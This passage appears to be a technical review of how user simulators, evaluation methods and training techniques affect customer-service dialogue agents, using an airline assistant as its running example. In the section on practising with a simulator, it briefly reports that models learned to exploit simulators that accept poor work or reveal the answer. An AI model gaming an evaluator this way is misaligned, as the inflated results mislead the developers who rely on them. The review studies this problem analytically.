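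They also matched the real conversations with similar ones from other real users, which gave baselines of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulators were far above both.

| Simulated user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users (baseline) | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
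| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

The researchers found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding conversations, it did well at asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions. But it rarely produced the terse, businesslike and commanding messages that real users sent, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they seldom used. The same omission would be serious for an airline, because such a simulator would fail to test messages like "cancel. 6 June".

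*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of real conversations. Most language models are trained to be helpful assistants, which may prepare them poorly to play an unhelpful customer. According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper also found that better assistants do not make better simulators. Mehri and colleagues found in their comparison that UserLM-8b had the lowest divergence on writing despite its small size. They caution that its training data overlap with the test's WildChat conversations, which may explain part of its advantage.

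UserLM-8b did much worse in the τ-bench study. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely simulators matched real users with an index from 0 to 100, which combined writing style, information given, clarification, reactions to errors, survey ratings and the agent's success rates. People scored 92.7 when one group of participants was compared with another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. UserLM-8b gave nearly twice as many identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. HumanLM-opinion, which was among the best on coding in the other study, had the lowest score of the models in the main results, at 46.9.

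The two studies don't contradict each other, because they use different tasks and measures. Imitating someone who wants help with an essay is easier in one respect than imitating a customer with a particular order number, a limited budget and a second choice. A simulator that is realistic in open-ended chat may therefore be unsuitable for testing an airline's assistant.

Using several simulators helps only if they behave differently. Mehri and colleagues found that many of the 24 simulators resembled one another, especially those from the same developer. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence on coding to 0.226, lower than with either model alone, but mixing two similar simulators did not help. Five similar simulators may all leave out the same difficult customers, so an assistant that does well with all five could still fail with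 those customers.

### When users and the automatic score disagree

The people in the τ-bench study also said whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers often differed from the database check. Zhou and colleagues report that, of the conversations that failed the check, users rated 70.6% as successful. Of those that passed, users rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

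The researchers found a weak association (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) between the automatic score and users' perception of task success, so their description of the two as unrelated is slightly too strong. When the score and the user disagree, either can be wrong. A passenger may be satisfied because the agent confirmed her refund, without knowing that it went to the wrong card. The automatic check accepts only one final database state, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another valid way. Earlier audits had also found errors in some τ-bench tasks and their scoring.

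User reports and database checks can also conflict when the agent correctly refuses a request. If the airline's rules forbid a refund and the agent explains this, the database should stay unchanged and the agent passes the check, but the passenger may reasonably report that she did not get what she asked for. The airline should record completed requests, correct refusals and partial successes as separate outcomes, then read the conversations in which the user's report conflicts with the database check.

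A language model's ratings cannot simply replace those of users. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again, but judged task success slightly more strictly than they did.

### Differences between groups of speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete τ-bench's retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, based on participants' self-reported race and dialect.

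The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

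These gaps may reflect more than dialect, because participants wrote their own messages and may also have differed in how much information they gave or how closely they followed the task. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user and 24.5% to the agent. With simulators, they attributed 40.0% to the simulated user and 48.9% to the agent. Attributing a failure to the user doesn't excuse the assistant, because a good representative can often correct a customer's misunderstanding. But developers who study only simulated failures would see too few of these misunderstandings.

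Seshadri and colleagues also tested whether simulated results predicted human ones. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both user and agent, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks averages 50% by design. The rate for speakers of Standard American English was almost the same, at 50.6%, because overestimates at some levels cancelled out underestimates at others. The average size of the gap between simulated and human success rates at each level was 11.7 percentage points for these speakers and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

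Some of those errors would have appeared even if people and simulators behaved the same way. A task that fails five times may still succeed occasionally. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those that failed all five runs would succeed about one time in seven when repeated with the same simulator. That accounts for perhaps 14 points of the 30.8% success rate that American participants achieved on these tasks. This effect hardly changes the other large gap, at the 60% level, where participants succeeded only 39.0% of the time. However, that level contains just three tasks.

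The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the user. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies using different simulators could therefore publish success rates almost 9 points apart for the same agent.

### Dividing the work between simulators and people

Simulators are most useful for comparing versions of an assistant under identical conditions. The airline could run each of 50 goals four times in each of five styles, for a total of 1,000 conversations. If a new version does worse only with terse users, developers should first check that each simulator gave all the required facts and followed its assigned style. They can then search those transcripts for the repeated calls or invented parameters that Shim and colleagues found.

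Estimating how often the assistant will succeed in service requires tests with real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving these users a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases, then checking whether the simulators' main conclusions still hold. If the simulators ranked version B above version A, people should test both versions. The participants should include enough people from each group the airline serves to compare the groups.

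The number of conversations a test needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8% would take about 160 conversations with people and 160 with a simulator. A gap of 5 points would take about 1,400 of each. Few companies will pay for that many human conversations, and a human test of ordinary size is too small to support a claim that a simulator is accurate to within a few points.

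Real users are also a better test of how people respond to the assistant itself. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with user studies in which the person and the AI had partly conflicting goals. The simulations reproduced the effects of personality fairly well but may have missed how strongly people react to visible traits of the AI. For example, an airline's assistant that withholds a refund option could seem acceptable in simulation but anger real passengers.

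Paid participants, however, have no real flight at stake and know they are being studied. The airline can check the results of both tests against a random sample of live conversations in each style by finding out what happened afterwards. A passenger who calls the next day to undo a cancellation is evidence of a failure that neither the database check nor a satisfied reply at the end of the chat would have revealed.

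## Training on a wider range of styles

If tests show that the airline's assistant serves terse passengers worse than polite ones, the developers can add terse messages to the training data, either by collecting real ones or by rewriting existing ones. They can also train the assistant on conversations with simulated passengers, or give more weight in training to the style with the most errors. Another option is to leave the recogniser unchanged and use a separate program to rewrite each message before the recogniser processes it. These methods are meant for style shifts. They don't supply a missing label, and they don't enable a recogniser that receives only the text to determine whether "Great, three hours" is sincere.

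### Collecting real messages

Only live messages are certain to give a system training data in passengers' actual wording. Gung and colleagues' tagger, for instance, scored 5.5 points higher when trained on other companies' real calls than on role-played ones.

Labelling is the main expense, and it is higher for rare styles. If 2% of passengers make their requests indirectly, a random sample needs 25,000 messages to yield 500 indirect requests. Developers can save work by searching the logs for likely examples and labelling only those, but they will miss requests that don't match their search criteria. For example, a filter for short messages finds "cancel. 6 June" but misses "So I guess I'm not flying on Friday". Developers should therefore also label some messages chosen at random.

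Using the assistant's own decisions as labels takes little work, but it can reinforce the assistant's mistakes. If the log records "cancel. 6 June" as a change of date, a model retrained on the log will learn the same mistake. Later events are better evidence of what the passenger wanted. If a member of staff took over the chat and cancelled the flight, the passenger probably wanted a cancellation. But passengers who gave up leave no such evidence, so the styles that the assistant handles worst may be the hardest to label this way.

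### Rewriting existing messages

An airline that hasn't launched a chatbot has no messages from customers to a chatbot, but it may have years of their chats with human staff. In *Mind the Gap*, Fulei Zhang and Zhou Yu of Amazon tested whether rewriting such chats with a language model could make them more useful for training.

Zhang and Yu first measured how customers write differently to human agents and to chatbots. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher than messages to chatbots for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, although none of the six scores measures length.

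They then took 13,000 opening messages from chats with human agents, each labelled with one intent, and had Claude rewrite them in two styles. The terse version was meant to score one point lower on politeness, grammar and vocabulary, and the enriched version one point higher. In their example, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?" They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a 2023 model since superseded, on the original, terse and enriched messages separately and on all three combined, and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots. The table compares the results with those from training on the original messages alone.

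| Messages | Politeness | Grammar | Vocabulary | Accuracy after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, to human agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terse rewrites | −18.7% | −15.8% | −12.8% | −2.6% |
| Enriched rewrites | +67.5% | +56.9% | +47.7% | −1.8% |
| All three pooled | +44.5% | +35.3% | +31.1% | +2.9% |
| Live, to chatbots | −12.7% | −5.0% | −1.4% | – |

(The last row restates the first comparison with the messages to human agents as the baseline.)

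Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs training on a range of styles, and that the terse rewrites failed because their range was too narrow. The style scores suggest another explanation, that the rewrites changed the style too much. Live messages were 5.0% less grammatical than the originals and almost as varied in vocabulary, while the terse rewrites were 15.8% less grammatical and 12.8% less varied. An airline could first run a small pilot to measure how passengers write to the chatbot, then set the rewriting targets to match.

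The gain from pooling may not come from variety either. If the pool contains every message in all three versions, it has about 39,000 examples, three times as many as any other training set. To separate the effect of size from that of variety, developers could train on 13,000 messages drawn from the pool, or pool three paraphrases that all keep the original style. The make-up of the pool is also unclear. An equal mix of the three versions would be 16.3% more polite than the originals, and at least about two-thirds of the messages would have to be enriched to reach 44.5%, so either the mix was unequal or some of the scores are wrong.

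Zhang and Yu report only relative changes and give no accuracy for messages to human agents, so it is unknown how much of the problem the pooled data solved. If accuracy had fallen from 90% on those messages to 87.5% on messages to chatbots, a 2.9% relative gain would recover all 2.5 points lost. If it had fallen to 70%, the same gain would recover about 2 of the 20 points lost. The gain is also small in absolute terms, amounting to about 31 of the 1,357 test messages at a baseline accuracy of 80%.

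### Rewriting live messages

Zhang and Yu also tried keeping the model trained on the original messages and rewriting live messages to resemble them. Claude scored each live message and left it alone if it scored above 2 for politeness, grammar and vocabulary. Otherwise, Claude rewrote it in a style drawn at random from the messages to human agents. Accuracy fell by 1.9%.

The researchers suspect that rewriting removed cues to the customer's intent. A rewriter has to interpret a terse message before expanding it. If it turns "cancel. 6 June" into "Could you please move my booking to 6 June?", the recogniser never receives the word "cancel". Developers can remove bad rewrites from a training set, but nobody can check a live rewrite before the assistant acts on it.

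This method needs no retraining, but it adds one model call to score each message and another to rewrite it. The study does not compare it with having the rewriter choose the intent itself, although the rewriter has to understand the message anyway. Rewriters have improved since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 1.9% loss may not recur with a current one. An airline that wants to try the method should give the recogniser the passenger's own words as well as the rewrite.

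### Giving the worst-served group more weight

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a style that makes up a fifth of the examples has a fifth of the influence. Suppose 80% of the airline's training messages are polite and 20% are terse, and that the developers can choose between two models:

| Model | Loss on polite messages | Loss on terse messages | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
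| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training prefers model A, because its average is lower. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, prefers model B. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe it as minimising the worst loss over a set of groups chosen in advance:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

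Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) is the average loss on training examples from group g.

The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies the weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current loss and η is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to one. With equal starting weights and η = 1, model A's losses would change the weights to 0.31 for polite messages and 0.69 for terse ones, so the next update to the model would count errors on terse messages more heavily.

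Group DRO needs a group label for every training message, though not for live ones. It also works less well with large networks, because they can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, and the losses no longer show which group will do worst on new messages. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO works much better if training stops early or puts a strong penalty on large parameters. With these changes, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, while average accuracy stayed high. They did not test dialogue systems.

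Reweighting cannot resolve sarcasm when the same words have different meanings in different groups. Suppose one group writes "Great, three hours" to say thanks and another writes it to complain. If the classifier gives "thanks" a probability of p and "complaint" the rest, the two losses are −ln(p) and −ln(1 − p). The larger loss is smallest when p is 0.5, so group DRO would make the classifier give both meanings equal probability. Telling them apart requires the flight record. Wrong labels cause similar trouble, because a group with many mislabelled messages keeps a high loss and group DRO keeps increasing its weight. And if the airline has only 50 terse messages, extra weight gives the model no new wordings to learn from.

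### Training with varied simulated users

A company can also generate whole conversations with difficult users and fine-tune its assistant on them. Shim and colleagues tried this with small models that a company might run to save money. Their simulated users had made untuned agents less successful.

Researchers had GPT-4.1-mini act as the agent in MultiWOZ booking tasks and kept 1,308 successful conversations with cooperative users. They split these into 25,511 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the agent's next step. After fine-tuning on these examples, three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters succeeded with cooperative users more than 90% of the time, up from less than 4% for most of them.

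Next, they fine-tuned one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, on two mixtures of the same total size. In the even mixture, 40% of the conversations had cooperative users, and each of the four difficult behaviours made up 15%. The other mixture also had 40% cooperative users, but incomplete messages made up 30% and the other three behaviours 10% each. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training users | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages | Average |
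|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Even mixture | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 | 86.9 |
| More incomplete messages | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

Because the number of conversations stayed the same, a larger training set cannot explain the improvement. Training on the mixtures also did not reduce performance with cooperative users, even though the mixtures contained less than half as many cooperative conversations.

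Most of the average gain came from users who asked for unavailable services. The model trained only on cooperative users had never needed to give up looking for a tool. It refetched documentation 1.86 times per conversation, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4.1-mini, whose conversations it was trained on. It probably lacked examples of an agent declining an impossible request and carrying on.

The test used the same simulator and the same four behaviours as the mixed training data. It therefore shows that a small model can learn to handle difficulties its developers anticipated, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a fifth behaviour or real customers. The benefit of doubling the share of incomplete messages is also uncertain, because each success rate comes from 356 conversations and chance alone could produce a difference of 3.9 points.

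### Why errors grow over turns

These training examples have the same weakness as old customer chats, because somebody else always wrote the assistant's side of the conversation so far. Human staff rarely misread "cancel. 6 June", so their chats contain few passengers replying "no, CANCEL it". An assistant that misreads such a message in service then faces a conversation unlike those in its training data, and may make further mistakes.

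Suppose that, on each turn of a conversation that still resembles the training data, the assistant has a probability ε of making a mistake. In the worst case, one mistake spoils every reply from then on. A mistake on the first of H turns costs H replies, a mistake on the second costs H − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad replies is then at most

εH + ε(H − 1) + … + ε = εH(H + 1)/2

If the assistant can recover immediately from each mistake, the expected number of bad replies is only εH. With an error rate ε of 2%, the worst case is 1.1 bad replies in H = 10 turns and 4.2 in 20, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 with recovery. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the worst case (quadratic growth) but only doubles the errors of an assistant that recovers (linear growth).

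Ross and colleagues proved the general result in 2011. They also showed that training can reduce the growth to linear if an expert gives corrections in the situations the learner itself reaches. At the airline, staff could read conversations where the assistant went wrong and write what it should have said next.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, apply the argument to language models that learn by reinforcement learning, where a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Let J be the expected total reward, R the largest reward for one turn, and ε_i the average difference between the trained model π and the transcripts' model π′ in how they choose a reply on turn i. Numbering turns from 0, they prove that

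|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R · Σ (H − i) · ε_i

An early difference counts for more because it affects more of the conversation. The formula gives an upper limit, so errors may grow more slowly in practice.

Letting the model practise with a simulated user solves this problem, but the simulated user may respond differently from a real one. Wang and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to the gap between a model's reward with simulated users and its reward with real ones, with ε_i replaced by δ_i, the difference between how simulated and real users respond. δ ranges from 0 to 2, and in a conversation with seven rounds, a δ of 0.25 makes the limit as large as the whole reward available. The theorem therefore gives a reason to want a realistic simulator, but no useful guarantee for one that is only fairly realistic.

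### Practising with a simulator

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, in two tasks. In one, the model revised a document with a user who gave incomplete instructions, and they scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference version. In the other, the model helped a student solve a maths problem. They compared reinforcement learning on fixed transcripts, with a simulator that followed a prompt, and with an "aligned" simulator fine-tuned on example conversations.

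| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Maths (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| Fixed transcripts | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Aligned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 |

Practice helped with maths whichever simulator played the student. In editing, the model did worse after practising with the prompted simulator than with no training. The researchers report that such simulators accept poor work too easily or reveal the reference answer, which they need to know to play their part. A model can learn to exploit this and then do badly with a less generous user. Practising with the aligned simulator did not make editing worse, but its lead of 0.8 over training on fixed transcripts there is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

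Calling the simulator "aligned" also overstates what the experiment showed. Wang and colleagues say they aimed to match human behaviour, but their example conversations came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The same model played the user in the final test and judged the maths answers, so the aligned simulator may have won because it had learned to imitate the test user. The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that an assistant does better when its practice users resemble the users it will meet. It does not show whether either simulator resembled people.

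In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used a stronger test. They trained simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters on human conversations, some of which included people's explanations of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They also rewarded the simulators for 13 realistic behaviours, such as hiding a preference, gradually changing what would count as a good answer or failing to cooperate with clarifying questions. They then trained agents in eight environments, with either their own simulator or GPT-5.5 as the user. Agents trained with their simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine simulators not used in training.

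Testing the agent with different simulators from the one used in training rules out the simplest explanation for its results, that it had only adapted to one simulator's patterns. But all nine test users were language models, which tend to resemble one another more than they resemble people. In related work described by Phan and colleagues, Suh and colleagues also tested their trained assistants with 283 people. A company should also test with people before concluding that a simulator has improved its service.

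The choice of user simulator affects how difficult an agent's training conversations are. According to Phan and colleagues, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading general-purpose models played the user. The human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2. If it comes from that study, part of the gap reflects a better agent, not easier users. *Flipping the Dialogue* still supports the point, because assistants scored lower when UserLM-8b played the user than when GPT-4o did, and UserLM-8b's conversations varied more in pace and vocabulary. An agent that trains only with general-purpose models will probably meet too few of the awkward conversations it needs to learn from.

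### Speech acts as an extra training signal

Developers can also train the model to predict each message's speech act as well as the usual label, which may make it rely less on vocabulary specific to one group of users.

Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, tested this on a related task, predicting whether a civil online discussion will turn hostile. They used discussions among Wikipedia editors, debates on Reddit and technical threads on GitHub. A large language model labelled each sentence in the training data with speech acts, such as criticising or disagreeing, from a list of 50 plus "other". On 85 sentences checked by hand, the model's agreement with a person was moderate for the full list and almost perfect for five broad categories.

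They then trained two networks built on RoBERTa. One predicts both speech acts and hostility from the same internal representation. The other predicts speech acts first, then uses them to predict hostility. Neither needs speech-act labels once it is in use. The table shows how well they worked on a website other than the one they were trained on. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over training sets of different sizes. It measures how well a model ranks discussions that turned hostile above those that stayed civil.

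| Trained on, tested on | Random ranking | No speech acts | Side by side | Speech acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Wikipedia, GitHub | 23.3 | 41.2 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit, Wikipedia | 50.0 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Reddit, GitHub | 23.3 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| GitHub, Wikipedia | 50.0 | 61.5 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| GitHub, Reddit | 50.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 | 56.0 |

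Predicting speech acts alongside hostility improved all six transfers between sites. Basing the hostility forecast on speech acts worked best when the test data came from GitHub, whose technical language differs most from that of the other two sites. On familiar data, that design did worse than RoBERTa alone on two of the three sites and no better on the third, apparently because it discarded useful information in the wording.

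Models trained on GitHub discussions still did poorly on Reddit. The best ranking score was 57.6, and on yes-or-no predictions no model had a macro F1 above 36.2, compared with 50 for random guessing. Half of the Reddit discussions turned hostile, so a model that gave every discussion the same answer would score 33. The cut-off tuned on GitHub was evidently wrong for Reddit. Choosing a new one with a few hundred labelled Reddit discussions might raise the F1 score, but it could not improve the ranking.

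How much speech acts help also depends on how much other data there is. RoBERTa alone did slightly better than the side-by-side network when there were 11,802 Reddit discussions to learn from. The speech-act labels came from a much larger model, so some of the benefit may come from that model's general ability to interpret conversation. Yuan and colleagues warn that this model can miss indirect meanings and may carry biases about dialect. The method looks worth trying for an airline with only a few hundred labelled messages, but results on hostility may not carry over to intents.

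### How to judge a repair

A model trained on terse messages should do better on terse messages. To find out whether it also handles unfamiliar styles better, developers can retrain it on every style except one, test it on the omitted style, and repeat this for each style. The training sets should all be the same size.

Suppose accuracy on terse messages was 70% before the repair. It rises to 74% when the new training data contain every other style, and to 88% when they contain terse messages as well. Of the 18 points gained, 14 depend on having terse examples and 4 come from a general improvement. The 4-point gain is the better guide to how much the repair will help when passengers write in a style nobody anticipated.

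Test messages should also come from a different source than the training messages, and should be real where possible. If one program rewrote all the training messages, its typical wording may appear in every style, including the one left out. Copies of a model trained on the same data can differ greatly on unfamiliar input, so developers should repeat the training several times and report the range of results.

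Results should include the accuracy for each style, especially the worst one. The two mixtures that Shim and colleagues tested have almost the same average accuracy, 86.9% and 86.6%, but their accuracies on the worst style are 78.4% and 82.3%. A company that looked only at the average would see no reason to consider the second mixture.

However, the lowest of several measurements tends to be too low. If a model's true accuracy is 85% on each of five styles and the developers test 200 messages per style, the lowest score will average about 82%. They should use one set of messages to identify the worst style and another to measure accuracy on it.

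The number of messages needed depends on the difference that the test has to detect. To compare two independent groups with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the approximate number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups do not differ, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. For a fall from 90% to 85%, this gives

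n = 7.85 · (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 683

A slightly more exact calculation gives about 685 messages per group. If the airline compares five styles this way, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 23%. Allowing only a 1% chance of a false alarm in each comparison keeps the overall chance below 5% but requires about 1,020 messages per group.

Testing the old and new versions of a model on the same messages takes fewer messages than testing each version on a separate set, because only messages where exactly one version is right affect the result. If 7% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, about 280 messages are enough to detect the 5-point drop in accuracy. The airline should also run this comparison on polite messages, in case retraining has made the assistant worse for the passengers it used to serve well.

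Rare styles remain a problem because finding 685 messages in a style that makes up 2% of traffic means searching about 34,000. If the airline can find only 100, it should report the margin of error, about 7 points either way at 85% accuracy, and not treat a small improvement as proof that the repair worked.

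## Handling speech acts the system was never taught

No label on the airline's list fits the message from the passenger who described how baggage staff handled her wheelchair and then wrote "I'm only telling you so it's on record". The system has to detect that no label fits and respond without doing harm. The developers then have to work out what passengers like her want and add a label for it.

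### Scoring how unfamiliar a message is

A detector gives each message a score and flags the message if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the highest probability that the recogniser gives to any label:

s(x) = max over k of P(y = k | x)

A low value suggests that no label fits. In the earlier example, her message scored 0.73 with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and it would score the same if every logit were 10 lower.

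The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ e^(zₖ)

The energy is −2.3 for the higher logits and 7.7 for the lower ones. High energy means weak evidence for every label, so the detector flags messages whose energy is above a threshold. But adding a constant to all the logits changes the energy without changing the usual classification loss, so ordinary training doesn't ensure that unfamiliar messages get high energy.

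The Mahalanobis distance uses the vector h that the recogniser computes just before its classification layer. For each label k, the developers average the vectors of its training messages to get a centre μₖ. They also compute a covariance matrix C, which describes how widely the vectors spread around their centres in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, adjusted for that spread:

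D(x) = min over k of (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A message 3 units from the nearest centre along the first dimension scores 3²/4 = 2.25. A message only 1.5 units away along the second scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9, so it counts as more unusual.

Developers can set the threshold without any out-of-scope examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, score a set of M in-scope messages that the detector has not trained on, then place the threshold so that it rejects a chosen share ε of them. The chance of rejecting a new in-scope message is then at most

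ε + 1/(M + 1)

With 199 messages and a budget of 5%, the limit is 5.5%. This guarantee assumes that live in-scope messages come from the same distribution as the calibration messages. If the airline calibrates on old, polite messages, the limit does not hold for terse passengers. The limit also applies only to the average, so one group can have far more of its messages rejected than another.

### CLINC150

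*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, which researchers still use to test detectors. It contains 22,500 messages covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope messages that match none of them. The table compares ways of using BERT to detect the out-of-scope messages. Recall is the percentage of these that BERT found.

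| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "out of scope" label, 100 training examples | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| Extra label, 250 training examples | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Threshold on the maximum probability | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| Separate classifier that first decides whether a message is in scope | 96.0 | 40.4 |

(The separate classifier learned from the 250 out-of-scope examples plus sentences from Wikipedia.)

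The open-source library Rasa NLU had the highest out-of-scope recall of any system, at 66%, though its in-scope accuracy was only 90.9%. These models are now obsolete, but two of the study's design choices still affect how to read newer results. Larson and colleagues measured recall and not false flags, reasoning that a wrongly flagged user can try again. That is less reassuring if the same users have to try again every time. Larson and colleagues also collected the out-of-scope messages in the same way as the in-scope ones, so the two sets are similar in style.

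The out-of-scope messages in CLINC150 are mostly questions and commands, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". These are unsupported requests rather than new speech acts, so the dataset is only indirect evidence about how a system would handle a passenger who only wants the airline to keep a record.

### New wording mistaken for a new act

Suppose the airline's detector processes 1,000 messages.

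| Messages | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Supported but terse | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Supported and ordinary | 850 | 4% | 34 |
| All | 1,000 | 10.4% | 104 |

The detector finds 40 of the 50 out-of-scope messages, but only 38% of its 104 flags are correct. It interrupts terse passengers 7.5 times as often as ordinary ones. The overall false-flag rate of 6.7% (64 out of 950) barely reflects this difference. If the developers could lower the false-flag rate for terse messages to 4% without missing more out-of-scope ones, the detector would raise 78 flags, and 51% of them would be correct.

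The choice of score affects how well a system detects unfamiliar text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared maximum probability from a RoBERTa classifier with perplexity from a fine-tuned GPT-2. They measured both with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution text is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

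| Trained on | New texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, maximum probability | Change in classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDb) | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
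| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |

Perplexity was better at detecting unfamiliar backgrounds, and maximum probability at detecting new categories. Bayes' rule explains why. If semantic features φ_s and background features φ_b are independent, then

P(y | x) ∝ P(φ_s | y) · P(φ_b | y) · P(y)

Background features are equally likely under every label, so P(φ_b | y) cancels when the label probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Style can therefore change the perplexity, which depends on all of the text, without changing an ideal classifier's confidence.

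A detector with a high AUROC can do harm when the classifier already handles the unfamiliar text well, as the Yelp result shows. Perplexity separated the business reviews from the film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier labelled the business reviews slightly more accurately than the film reviews. An assistant that declined to answer whenever perplexity was high would have rejected messages it could interpret correctly. Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the classifier to such texts instead of detecting them.

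Maximum probability fails to detect unfamiliar input when the classifier relies on shortcuts. On sentence pairs designed to exploit one such shortcut, its AUROC was 55.0, where 50 is chance. Perplexity can fail on repetitive text because repetition is easy for language models to predict. Some highly repetitive test sentences therefore scored as more familiar than the training data.

Better embeddings do not necessarily help with new speech acts. In their 2022 paper on sentence embeddings, Chen and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using the average of the word vectors from all of RoBERTa's layers, where earlier detectors used a single vector from the last layer. This made the detector far more sensitive to style. With film reviews from SST-2 as the familiar data, the AUROC for detecting IMDb reviews rose from 69.9 to 97.6. But the detector hardly improved at finding unsupported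 intents, as its AUROC for CLINC150's out-of-scope messages rose only from 97.6 to 97.9.

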